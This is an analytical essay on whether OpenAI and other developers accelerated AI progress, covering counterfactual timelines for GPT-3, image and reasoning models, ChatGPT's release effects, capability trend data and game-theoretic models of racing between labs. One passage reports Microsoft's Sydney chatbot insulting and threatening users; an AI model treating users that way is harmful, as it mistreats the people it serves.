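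Cottier also estimated when people in the field would have expected a model that used as much compute as GPT-3. Combining two readings of the trend in training compute with one researcher's guess, he estimated that GPT-3 arrived about 11 months early, with a range of 5 to 17 months. The sizes of earlier models suggest a similar gap. The largest published language model of this kind grew from OpenAI's GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019, to Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with 17 billion a year later. At that pace, somebody would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion in early 2021, about eight months after OpenAI did. Neither estimate is very independent of OpenAI's work, since GPT-2 had helped to start the trend.

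These figures all assume a world without GPT-3 but with everything else OpenAI had done. Without OpenAI, the world would also have lacked GPT-2 and the scaling laws, and Irving himself had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019. The delay would presumably have been longer, though OpenAI's researchers would have worked somewhere else, and several had come from Google.

For chatbots, unreleased systems cause the larger error. Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021, 18 months before ChatGPT, but didn't let the public use it freely. Turc told Cottier that ethical concerns were the most important reason. Google opened its chatbot Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA, in March 2023. Measured by release date, Google was almost four months behind OpenAI, but by then it had had a conversational system for nearly two years.

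LaMDA was less finished than ChatGPT. Cottier thinks its underlying 137-billion-parameter model was probably weaker than GPT-3, and OpenAI had trained ChatGPT further to follow instructions. Still, LaMDA's existence makes it unlikely that the world would have waited years for someone to build a machine that could hold a conversation. It is harder to say how long the public would have waited to use one, because Google was in no hurry to release LaMDA.

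### Text-to-image models

DALL-E compresses a picture into a sequence of tokens, small units from a fixed vocabulary, and its transformer learns to continue a caption with picture tokens much as GPT-3 continues text. CogView does the same with Chinese captions. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *CogView*, acknowledge that DALL-E came out first but describe the two ideas as independent. They think the approach "comes naturally" once transformers and a good method of compressing pictures are available. *From paintbrush to pixel* (2023), a review of AI art models, treats the two systems as concurrent.

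The CogView team had DALL-E's paper before it finished its own. Both teams found that training kept breaking down in the 16-bit number format that large models use to save memory. OpenAI mainly blamed numbers that became too small for the format, and the CogView team blamed numbers that became too large. Ding and colleagues call OpenAI's remedy complex and slow, and describe a simpler one they devised. They also disagree with OpenAI's advice to give the caption less weight in training. The team may have had an earlier hint as well, since the journalist Karen Hao reported in early 2020 that OpenAI was secretly training a system on images and text. The CogView team therefore probably came up with the idea independently but had a little help with the finished model. Without DALL-E, CogView or something like it would probably still have appeared in 2021.

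The 2022 models used diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture emerges. Google published Imagen seven weeks after DALL-E 2, which is very little time to design, train and evaluate a model of that size, so Google must have been well under way already. Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download in August 2022, grew out of a method that university researchers in Germany and the start-up Runway had published in December 2021, before DALL-E 2 was public.

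Stable Diffusion did depend on OpenAI's work to process captions. It used part of CLIP, a model for matching pictures to text that OpenAI had released for free. But Imagen used a Google language model instead and worked very well, so CLIP was replaceable. Without the teams that built them first, the good text-to-image models of 2022 would probably have been delayed by a few months at most.

Cost is a likely reason these models spread faster than GPT-3, since many more organisations could afford to train them. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Epoch AI notes that even Stable Diffusion 3, a much later image model, reportedly used less than 10²³.

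### Reasoning models

OpenAI trained o1 to reason using reinforcement learning. When it released a preview in September 2024, it showed that the model's accuracy on competition mathematics rose steadily with more of this training and with more computing time per answer. It did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Ten weeks after that preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model. In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, which roughly matched o1 on mathematics and coding tests, along with the method used to train it.

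The method was fairly simple. DeepSeek gave a strong language model problems with checkable answers, rewarded it for getting them right, and repeated this many times. One version learned to reason at length without any human-written examples of reasoning, although DeepSeek used some to make the finished R1's answers readable. DeepSeek therefore learned from o1 mainly that such training was worth the compute. OpenAI has said it saw signs that DeepSeek trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, while DeepSeek says it did not deliberately copy reasoning from them.

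By September, DeepSeek already had the reinforcement-learning algorithm that it later used for R1, which it had published in February 2024. Other developers were close too. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, which learned to prove mathematical theorems by reinforcement learning, and in December Google released an experimental reasoning model. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, described a method much like DeepSeek's on the day R1 came out.

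Some of these teams may have known about OpenAI's plans. Press reports of a reasoning breakthrough at OpenAI, called Q*, had circulated since November 2023. Nobody has measured how much time such hints saved. If they saved between zero and eight months, a model like o1 would have arrived between four months and a year later without OpenAI. The lower half of that range seems more likely, because so many teams reached similar results at about the same time.

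### Cheap compute or a bet on scale

One explanation for these short delays is that the conditions for the advances were already in place. Chips were getting cheaper, the web supplied the text and pictures, and researchers published most of what they found. OPT's final training run cost about $1.7 million, a seventh of what GPT-3's cost. Most of that saving came from chips that were developed independently of GPT-3, since Nvidia launched them the same month the GPT-3 paper appeared. On this view, OpenAI built GPT-3 first because it was willing to pay a high price early, and somebody else would have built a similar model as the price fell.

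Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* counts 5 models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024. GPT-4 was the first model trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. The first from another developer was Inflection-2, which the start-up Inflection announced in November 2023, eight months after GPT-4. In 2025, about two years after GPT-4's release, Epoch AI counted 33 models at that scale, from 12 developers in the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia.

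That count is approximate. Most developers no longer disclose their compute, so Epoch often inferred it from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative, and it lists another 22 models that might have passed the threshold. More seriously, the count doesn't show that generative AI was inevitable, because nearly all of these developers were using an approach that OpenAI had shown to work. Even if none of them would have tried it first, a dozen developers would be just as likely to have reached GPT-4's scale in 2025.

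The years before GPT-3 provide evidence that somebody had to bet on large language models. Google's sister company DeepMind passed 10²³ FLOP of training compute in 2017 with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which played Go. According to Epoch AI, the next model at a similar scale was Google's chatbot Meena, in 2020. Google had invented the transformer in 2017, but nobody trained one with that much compute for almost three years. Researchers needed some of that time to learn, and compute was more expensive in 2017. But Google could have afforded a large language model well before 2020 if its leaders had expected one to be worth the money.

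Small experiments gave researchers limited reason to expect large gains from scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, so a researcher who compared the two on a small budget would have seen an 8-fold gain, while a rich company could have had a gain of 77-fold or more. OpenAI's scaling laws made a large training run easier to justify, because a developer could predict its result from a series of small ones. Even so, somebody had to believe that lower prediction error would lead to useful abilities, and somebody had to pay for the run. A small group of researchers at OpenAI believed it, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion in the company in 2019.

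The bet seems to have mattered most for GPT-3, the only step where well-equipped rivals held back mainly because they didn't believe in it. It mattered much less for the image models and o1, since several teams were already working on similar systems. Falling costs limit how long the wait for GPT-3 could have been. In 2020 a developer needed tens of millions of dollars and a good deal of conviction to build such a model. By 2022 it would have taken a few million dollars, and a company might have done it as a fairly ordinary research project. Without OpenAI, GPT-3 could easily have arrived one or two years later, but a ten-year delay is hard to believe.

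The delays at each step don't simply add up. If the transformer had come in 2019 instead of 2017, chips would have kept improving in the meantime, and GPT-3 might have followed it in two years instead of three. The two-year delay could then have shrunk to one year by the time of ChatGPT. Unused chips, methods or ideas that pile up during a delay are called an overhang, and they allow faster progress once the missing piece arrives.

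## Did public releases speed AI up, or only show how far it had come?

Building a model and releasing it are separate decisions, sometimes years apart. Google had LaMDA for almost two years before the public could talk to a version of it freely. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Microsoft and Google rushed to release their own chatbots, and investment in the field rose sharply.

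ChatGPT's release may mainly have shown people how far AI had come, rather than speeding it up. The model behind ChatGPT already existed, as did several models at other companies, so people might soon have learned this anyway.

### What a release changes

A release can speed up later progress in several ways. Investors put in more money when they see customers. Skilled people move into the field. Rivals release their own models sooner, perhaps by cutting safety testing. Other teams copy whatever methods the developer discloses, and the developer learns from what its users type. *Was releasing Claude-3 net-negative?*, a forum post about one of Anthropic's later models, criticizes people for lumping several different mechanisms together as "race dynamics".

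A public release can speed AI up by disclosing methods, prompting rivals to release sooner, or increasing investment, and one release can do some of these much more than others. ChatGPT's release disclosed little about methods, because OpenAI published no paper with it and had already described the main training technique in March 2022. It affected rivals' release dates quickly, with Google and Microsoft both announcing chatbots in the same week of February 2023. The effect on investment took longer. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about as much on buildings and equipment in 2023 as in 2022, and their spending rose sharply only in 2024.

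Showing how far AI has come changes only what people know, but it can still set off every other way a release might speed AI up, because investors and rivals act on what they learn. Everyone can therefore accept that money followed ChatGPT, but people disagree about how much later the same money would have come without it.

A participant in a 2023 forum debate about OpenAI described two deliberately oversimplified worlds. In the first, the price of compute alone determines when very powerful AI arrives, so an early release lets everyone see an intermediate product sooner but doesn't change that date. In the second, progress depends on new ideas and on someone being willing to try expensive old ones, so showing that large language models work brings forward everything that follows. The participant thought the real world was closer to the second. That seems right for GPT-3, which well-equipped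 rivals had not thought worth building. It fits ChatGPT less well, because several companies had already invested in large language models by late 2022.

### Ten billion dollars, in weeks

The most detailed attempt to measure ChatGPT's effect is an argument from early 2023 between Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka. Christiano had worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Christiano wanted to make AI safer, but OpenAI also used RLHF to train ChatGPT, and critics said his work had made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous capabilities.

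*Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) defends that research. Christiano's "wild guess" was that his part in RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since three-tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days.

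Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where the post appeared, thought this was far too low. In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he estimated that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He attributed most of that effect to RLHF, which he thought was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

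Christiano rejected both parts. He said that OpenAI had improved the underlying model a good deal since GPT-3, and that it was fairer to compare two versions of GPT-3.5. OpenAI had trained one to imitate answers that human reviewers rated highly and a later one with RLHF, and the later one was only modestly better on similar tasks. He thought ChatGPT became popular because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to users, made it easy to try, and released it to people who hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought training on examples of good conversations would have had much the same effect.

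Habryka thought he had evidence against this a few weeks later, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some of its users. Another commenter had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney on example conversations without RLHF. If the guess was right, a large company needed RLHF to make a chatbot it could sell, but Microsoft hadn't described how it trained Sydney.

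They also disagreed about whether anyone else would have used RLHF. Christiano expected that the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT would have built it, or something equally good, without his work. Habryka wanted to see examples of RLHF at organisations with no connection to Christiano's group. DeepMind had published an RLHF-trained chatbot, Sparrow, two months before ChatGPT. But its senior author, Geoffrey Irving, had started OpenAI's team for applying RLHF to language models, so Sparrow is poor evidence of independent invention.

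The $10 billion matters more here than RLHF does, because it is an estimate for the release as a whole. Habryka justified it as follows:

1. Total investment in AI in 2023 would be about $200 billion to $500 billion.
2. Investment varies by about 50% from year to year, depending on the market and on how well products do.
3. About half of that variation comes from products, which makes $50 billion to $125 billion.
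4. ChatGPT was by far the most successful AI product, so it could plausibly account for 8% to 20% of the product share, or $10 billion.

Christiano had first objected that if every important event got this much credit, the effects would add up to far more than the total variation. He later withdrew part of this objection because independent effects don't simply add up. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes can each move it by $10 billion, because their squares add up (100 × 10² = 100²). Once he saw how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment, he was happy to accept the $10 billion figure.

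That still leaves the question of what $10 billion does to the calendar. Out of $200 billion to $500 billion, it is an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that an increase of that size would bring AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. He didn't show his working, but a simple calculation gives similar numbers. If a year's extra spending bought progress in proportion, then

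*weeks gained = 52 × extra investment / total investment*

However, doubling the money doesn't double the progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work and new staff take time to learn. The last column below assumes that 1% more money produces 0.4% more progress, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Total AI investment in 2023 | $10 billion as a share | Weeks gained, in proportion | Weeks gained, with diminishing returns |
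|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 2% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| $200 billion | 5% | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| $150 billion | 6.7% | 3.5 | 1.4 |

The bottom row reflects another commenter's doubts about Habryka's total. The commenter calculated that a single technology company would have to hire about 55,000 people to invest $50 billion in 2023, and he expected the big companies to invest about $50 billion between them. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups gives $150 billion, which changes the result by less than a week.

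Habryka reached a much higher number because he counted each dollar attracted by ChatGPT as three to five dollars, thinking it would go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment does. Multiplying the last column by three to five gives between one and seven weeks. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to competition between companies. Overall, he estimated that ChatGPT had shortened the time to AGI by 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano estimated that simply not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. After the UBS figures came out, Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half.

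The two agreed on the money, but their estimates of the time differed by a factor of four or more. Most of that difference comes from Habryka's multiplier and the small chance he gave to a very large effect. Neither of them had data on the multiplier or on that chance.

### How soon would people have noticed anyway?

Christiano's main argument was that ChatGPT had exposed "a big mismatch between people's perceptions of LM [language model] abilities and reality." He said someone would have exposed it eventually, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

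The dates support him. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's success can't have paid for GPT-4 or sped up its training. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement on that date without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT brought the excitement forward by 15 weeks. It could have brought AGI forward by the full 15 weeks only if later progress depended solely on the time since the excitement began. On this assumption about GPT-4, Habryka's upper figure of 16 weeks looks too high, and his lower figure implies that AGI moved forward by about half of the 15 weeks.

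The assumption could be wrong, though. Without ChatGPT, OpenAI might have offered GPT-4 only to software developers, as it had first done with GPT-3, and the public might have taken much longer to notice. OpenAI might also have released GPT-4 later.

Forecasts from before ChatGPT, collected in 2023 by the blog Planned Obsolescence, show how large the mismatch was. In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted how well the best models would do on two difficult tests by June 2022. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, they expected the top score to rise from 44% to 57%, and it reached 68%. On MATH, a set of school mathematics competition problems, they expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model got 50%. Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH was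 even lower, and he believed most of his colleagues expected still slower progress.

Those results came out five months before ChatGPT, and some specialists learned from them before its release. In mid-2022 Steinhardt made new predictions for July 2023, and this time the real scores fell near the middle of his range, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

Many others hadn't. Planned Obsolescence recounts that machine-learning researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in the same summer expected it to take years before AI could write a high-school history essay. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do it within months. Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most eminent researchers, told the US Senate in 2023 that the leap had surprised him and many others. Evidently a professional forecaster could be persuaded by a published test score, but most researchers, and nearly all investors, needed to see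 the technology work. This is some evidence against the idea that people would have noticed without a popular release, though it doesn't show that the release had to be ChatGPT.

### The Claude that Anthropic held back

According to NDTV, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast in February 2026 that the company had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and chose not to release it for fear of starting an arms race. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after OpenAI had started one. Amodei thought that by waiting, "probably the world gained a few months" and Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI.

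It is believable that Anthropic's wait made the public learn about chatbots a few months later. That figure is too high for the delay to powerful AI, unless each month of public excitement brings AGI a month closer. If a 15-week change in the release date shifts AGI by one to four weeks, as Christiano estimates, a three-month wait would have delayed AGI by a few days to three weeks. Amodei also has a reason to describe the choice favourably. But waiting did hurt Anthropic, and the case shows that a leading developer can hold back a marketable product, at least until a rival releases one.

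Holding Claude back may not have hidden it from competitors. One commenter claimed that OpenAI employees had heard about Claude's abilities, and gave about a 30% chance that OpenAI built ChatGPT in large part because somebody there had seen or heard of a demonstration. Press reports in early 2023 described OpenAI as rushing ChatGPT out because it worried that rivals would launch a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready. If Anthropic was one of those rivals, it added to the pressure to release even though it hadn't released Claude.

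In 2023 another commenter guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution) three to five months closer, mainly because he thought OpenAI would have released ChatGPT and GPT-4 later without Anthropic as a competitor. He thought very few companies were near the frontier, so adding one made a large difference. He expected the effect to grow as each company's new features pressured the others to respond.

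The reply he received was that shifting a product's release by some months doesn't shift transformative AI by the same amount. The leading companies already had plenty of money and would have kept researching at nearly full speed between ChatGPT and GPT-4. And if a burst of investment was going to happen anyway, having it three months sooner brings transformative AI forward by three months at most. This is a strong objection to treating three to five months as a minimum. It is weaker against the claim that Anthropic made the field permanently more competitive, since that could speed up progress in every later year.

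François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made the opposite claim in June 2024, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years" (*Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*). He said OpenAI had caused the leading laboratories to stop publishing their research, and that excitement about language models had drawn money and people away from every other approach. He said progress was faster in 2015 or 2016, when perhaps a thousandth as many people worked on AI but they explored more directions.

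His argument is a reminder that the same mechanisms can slow progress. A release that persuades rivals to keep their methods secret removes one way that progress spreads. But for the one advance where the effect of secrecy is easiest to assess, it seems to have delayed rivals by only months. OpenAI hid how it had trained o1, and DeepSeek roughly matched the model four months later.

Chollet's second reason assumes that language models are, in his words, an "off-ramp" on the way to AGI. His evidence was ARC, a set of visual puzzles he had designed so that memorised knowledge would help little, and he doubted that a language model would reach 80% on it within a year. Six months later OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason, scored 76% within the contest's computing limit and 88% with much more computing. Reasoning was arguably the new ingredient he had been asking for, but OpenAI had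 added it to a language model, which makes it hard to believe that the industry's focus on such models delayed AGI by five to ten years.

### Looking for a bend in the trend

Measurements of AI capabilities might show whether ChatGPT sped up progress. If its release only revealed what already existed, the best models should have kept improving at the old rate, and any later change in that rate should coincide with a new technical method. If the release sped AI up, the rate should have increased, but only after companies had time to raise money, buy chips and train models on them, which might well take a year or two.

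AI progress did not obviously speed up in the first year after ChatGPT's release. METR's time horizon kept doubling about every seven months, as it had before. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in early 2024. Since then the lead has changed 17 times, and the median leading model has stayed on top for about seven weeks. ChatGPT might therefore have helped more companies reach the frontier without at first making the frontier advance faster.

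AI progress sped up in 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* puts the growth in time horizons at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. In Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score on the index rises by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also finds a 40% acceleration in METR's series, dated to October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* (April 2026) tested several curves by how well each predicted results it had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence on three of the four measures that progress was faster than a single straight line from 2023 would predict.

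But reasoning models arrived in the same year, starting with OpenAI's preview of o1 in September 2024, and Epoch AI thinks they are the likely cause of the change. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* shows the frontier rising by 14 points a year since that preview, compared with 6 a year for models that don't use reasoning. If most of the increase came from a new training method, the money ChatGPT brought in may have contributed little to it.

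The dates don't quite fit that explanation either. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* finds that the best-fitting change in METR's series comes in February or March 2024, about half a year before the o1 preview, and several models without built-in reasoning are already on the faster trend. RLHF fits worse, since OpenAI was using it by early 2022. Money raised after ChatGPT would fit the early date fairly well, as would Anthropic's arrival as a serious competitor to OpenAI. But these estimates of when the change came range from February to October, which is too wide to separate causes that arose within months of one another.

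The causes are also not independent, because large-scale reinforcement learning needs chips and staff, and some of the money for both came from ChatGPT's success. Suppose ChatGPT caused only a small part of the acceleration. Over two years at 15 points a year, the index would gain 30 points, compared with 16 at the old rate. The extra 14 points would have taken 21 months at the old rate. If ChatGPT caused a tenth of that extra gain, it brought the frontier forward by about nine weeks, which is within Habryka's range. If it caused a fiftieth, the frontier moved forward by less than two weeks, which is within Christiano's.

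The data can't distinguish between those two. A single jump forward would be even harder to see. At the old doubling rate, a gain of 16 weeks would raise the time horizon on a given date by a factor of 1.4, and a gain of four weeks by 1.1, but the top of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 13 times the bottom. METR's series also includes only a few models from before ChatGPT, and Epoch AI advises caution with its own estimates from before 2023.

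The measurements make it unlikely that ChatGPT caused a large, immediate jump in what the best models could do, or that progress suffered the long setback Chollet described. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks for the whole effect looks a little low, because it is hard to believe that so much money and so many new competitors contributed almost nothing to the faster progress of 2024. A few weeks to three months seems reasonable, though this range rests more on judgment than on the trend lines.

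### Did the public get more warning?

People who defend early releases often argue that such releases alert the public. Before ChatGPT, few politicians or journalists took the risks of advanced AI seriously, and afterwards many did. On this view, OpenAI helped the world by releasing a useful but visibly fallible system to the public while AI was still fairly weak.

One reply is that the alarm might have come at the same level of capability anyway. Suppose people become alarmed when they first use a system about as good as GPT-4, whoever makes it and whenever it appears. If a release brings forward that system and all its successors by the same amount, the alarm and the dangerous systems both come sooner, and people get no more time between them. In that case, the release does cause the public's alarm, but that is no reason to be grateful for it. Much of the alarm did follow GPT-4. The open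 letter calling for a six-month pause on training stronger systems appeared on 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release and almost four months after ChatGPT's.

If GPT-4 would have alerted the public without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT gave the warning 15 weeks early. On Christiano's figures, it also brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, so the public gained a net 11 to 14 weeks of warning. On Habryka's figures, the result ranges from a gain of seven weeks to a loss of one. These estimates are rough, but even on Habryka's, ChatGPT probably did slightly more to warn people than to hurry the danger, in timing alone. The comparison leaves out Habryka's other worry, that with Google and Microsoft both committed to AI, there would be more companies to restrain and stronger opposition to regulating them.

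The pace of releases may also matter. One participant in the debate over OpenAI thought Google and others were only about six months from releasing their own chatbots, but suspected that slower releases would have let people get used to each product. ChatGPT, Bing and GPT-4 arrived within four months, and the speed was part of what frightened people. Legislators also need time to write laws, including those they passed after ChatGPT, so starting even a few weeks earlier can help them if the technology has sped up by less than that.

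A developer can give a warning without releasing a product to millions of users. It can publish test results, demonstrate a model to governments, or announce it while limiting who may use it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in 2026. Rivals still learn what is possible, though, and the experience of 2022 suggests that test results alone persuade few people.

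## If someone else would build it anyway, does one developer's restraint matter?

Anthropic kept its first Claude private in 2022, but OpenAI released a chatbot to the public within months. People in the field often take cases like this as a reason not to hold back. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's models, gave the best-known version of this argument after leaving Google in 2023. He told *The New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

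Hinton was talking about work he had already done. A company that wants to justify building its next model needs a longer argument:

1. Other people will build powerful AI whatever I do.
2. My abstaining would therefore change little.
3. I would build it more safely than they would.
4. So I should build it.

Anthropic's founders reasoned roughly that staying out of AI development would either deprive humanity of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, but that rushing to build it would be reckless (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Anthropic therefore looked for a way to build carefully and still succeed commercially.

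The two halves of his first point are in tension. If others will build AI anyway, humanity gets most of the benefits without Anthropic. A company that disclaims the risks because someone else would have caused them can't also take credit for the cures. It can claim only the difference its presence makes.

### Will others build it?

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom describing the general view, which he apparently rejects, that the more powerful a technology promises to be, the surer we can be that somebody, somewhere, will pursue it.

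Grace thinks people overrate how strongly economic forces push someone to build a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. She also points to technologies that societies have deliberately held back, such as human cloning, and concludes that people make real choices about what to build.

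Her examples are good evidence against a general law, but they don't help a company that is deciding what to do in 2026. Several rich competitors are already building frontier models, and they won't stop just because one of them does. The first premise is true for that company, at least for the next few years. It may still be false for the companies as a group, or under different laws. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation affects which uses of a technology make money. He also notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so its leaders have reasons other than safety to believe that someone else would build it anyway.

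### How little is "little"?

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined excuses of this kind in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". One of his examples is a scientist who defends taking a job developing chemical and biological weapons by saying that someone else would otherwise have taken it.

People also say that their own contribution is too small to matter, which Glover treats as a separate excuse. He imagines a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are about to eat, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit steals one villager's lunch. Before the next raid the bandits develop scruples, so this time each takes one bean from every bowl, a loss nobody can notice. Every bandit can now say that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when a harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible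 for a share of it, even if the share is too small to notice.

The same reasoning applies to time. If a thousand researchers together bring a dangerous capability forward by a year, each accounts for about nine hours on average. The capability still arrives a year sooner, even if each researcher thinks nine hours is harmless.

The bean example doesn't answer Hinton's excuse, which is like a bandit saying that another bandit was waiting outside and would have taken the same beans. If the replacement is certain and complete, abstaining doesn't change the outcome. Someone might still refuse on principle, and Glover discusses Alexander Solzhenitsyn's view that even if a lie comes into the world, it should not come through me. But anyone who judges actions by their results has to ask how complete the replacement would be.

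When one AI developer holds back, others usually make up for only part of the lost work. Whoever takes over may arrive later, be less able, or leave a gap in the team they came from. Even GPT-3, which several rivals could have afforded to build, might have come a year or two later without OpenAI.

Grace suspects that people treat a slowdown that can't last forever as no slowdown, and a regulation that won't stop every dangerous project as worthless. She replies that a one-year delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, and only a tiny fraction of them need to go into something useful. Relations between countries may also improve in that time, and public opinion can change very fast, as it did at the start of the pandemic in February 2020. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, guessed that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook would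 destroy the world about a year later. He meant that as a reason for despair, but it implies that restraint by both companies would gain about a year.

### Is it an arms race?

A developer who says it has to build because others will is assuming that building is the best response to a rival who builds. Grace tests this assumption with three simple games in which two developers each decide whether to build. A developer loses 1 unit by building, but takes 10 units from the other if it builds alone. The games differ in how likely everyone is to be destroyed if at least one of them builds, in which case each side loses 10 units.

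| What happens | My payoff if building is safe | If it has a 50% chance of destroying everyone | If it certainly destroys everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only I build | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only my rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

If building is safe, this is an ordinary arms race. I do better by building whether or not my rival does, although if we both build, we end up worse off than if neither had. If building is certain to destroy everyone, I should never build, even if my rival is about to. If the chance of destruction is 50%, I should build if my rival builds and hold back otherwise.

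If I keep her other numbers and change only the risk, the game is an arms race below 45%. Between 45% and 90% each side should copy the other, and above 90% neither should build. Grace stresses that the numbers are made up, and the 90% especially shouldn't be taken seriously. It is so high because the game scores a rival's victory at −10, the same as the end of the world. If I score it at −2 instead, a side whose rival is building should stop once the risk passes 50%. People who think a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as extinction will therefore race at risks that would deter almost anyone else. So it matters whether Amodei is right about what authoritarian governments would do with AI, and how likely they are to get it first.

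The 50% game also shows how a belief that AI is inevitable can be self-fulfilling. Two developers who trust each other can both hold back and get 0. But a developer who thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that the other will build expects a higher average payoff from building too. If both think this, they both build and each gets −6.

Fear of a rival can also persist after the rival has stopped competing. The United States began work on an atomic bomb largely because scientists feared that Germany would get one first. The German army gave up on producing a bomb in 1942, but the Americans kept working for years without knowing this. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in late 1944, after he learned that Germany had no bomb on the way, but hardly anyone followed him.

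AI companies have put similar reasoning into their rules. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, points out that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have a case for doing so, since its caution protects people less when an equally dangerous product is already on sale. But if every company has such a rule, the least careful one can lower the standard for all.

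### A model of cutting corners

In Grace's games a developer either builds or doesn't. Real developers can also build more or less carefully. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled that choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), with these assumptions:

- Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum *M*. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1.
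- Safety slows a team down. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first.
- The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.
- A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. The number *e* is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing.

If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of *n* teams does best by choosing

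*s* = *M* / (*n* × *e*)

or *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, again up to 1. With any more caution than that, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake.

The table shows an example calculated from these formulas with *M* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, so that a team values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own.

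| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Chance of disaster if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 61% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% |

Adding teams makes a disaster more likely in both columns. Armstrong and his co-authors found one exception, which occurs when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Extra teams can then reduce the danger, because the winner is likely to be a very capable team that could be careful and still win.

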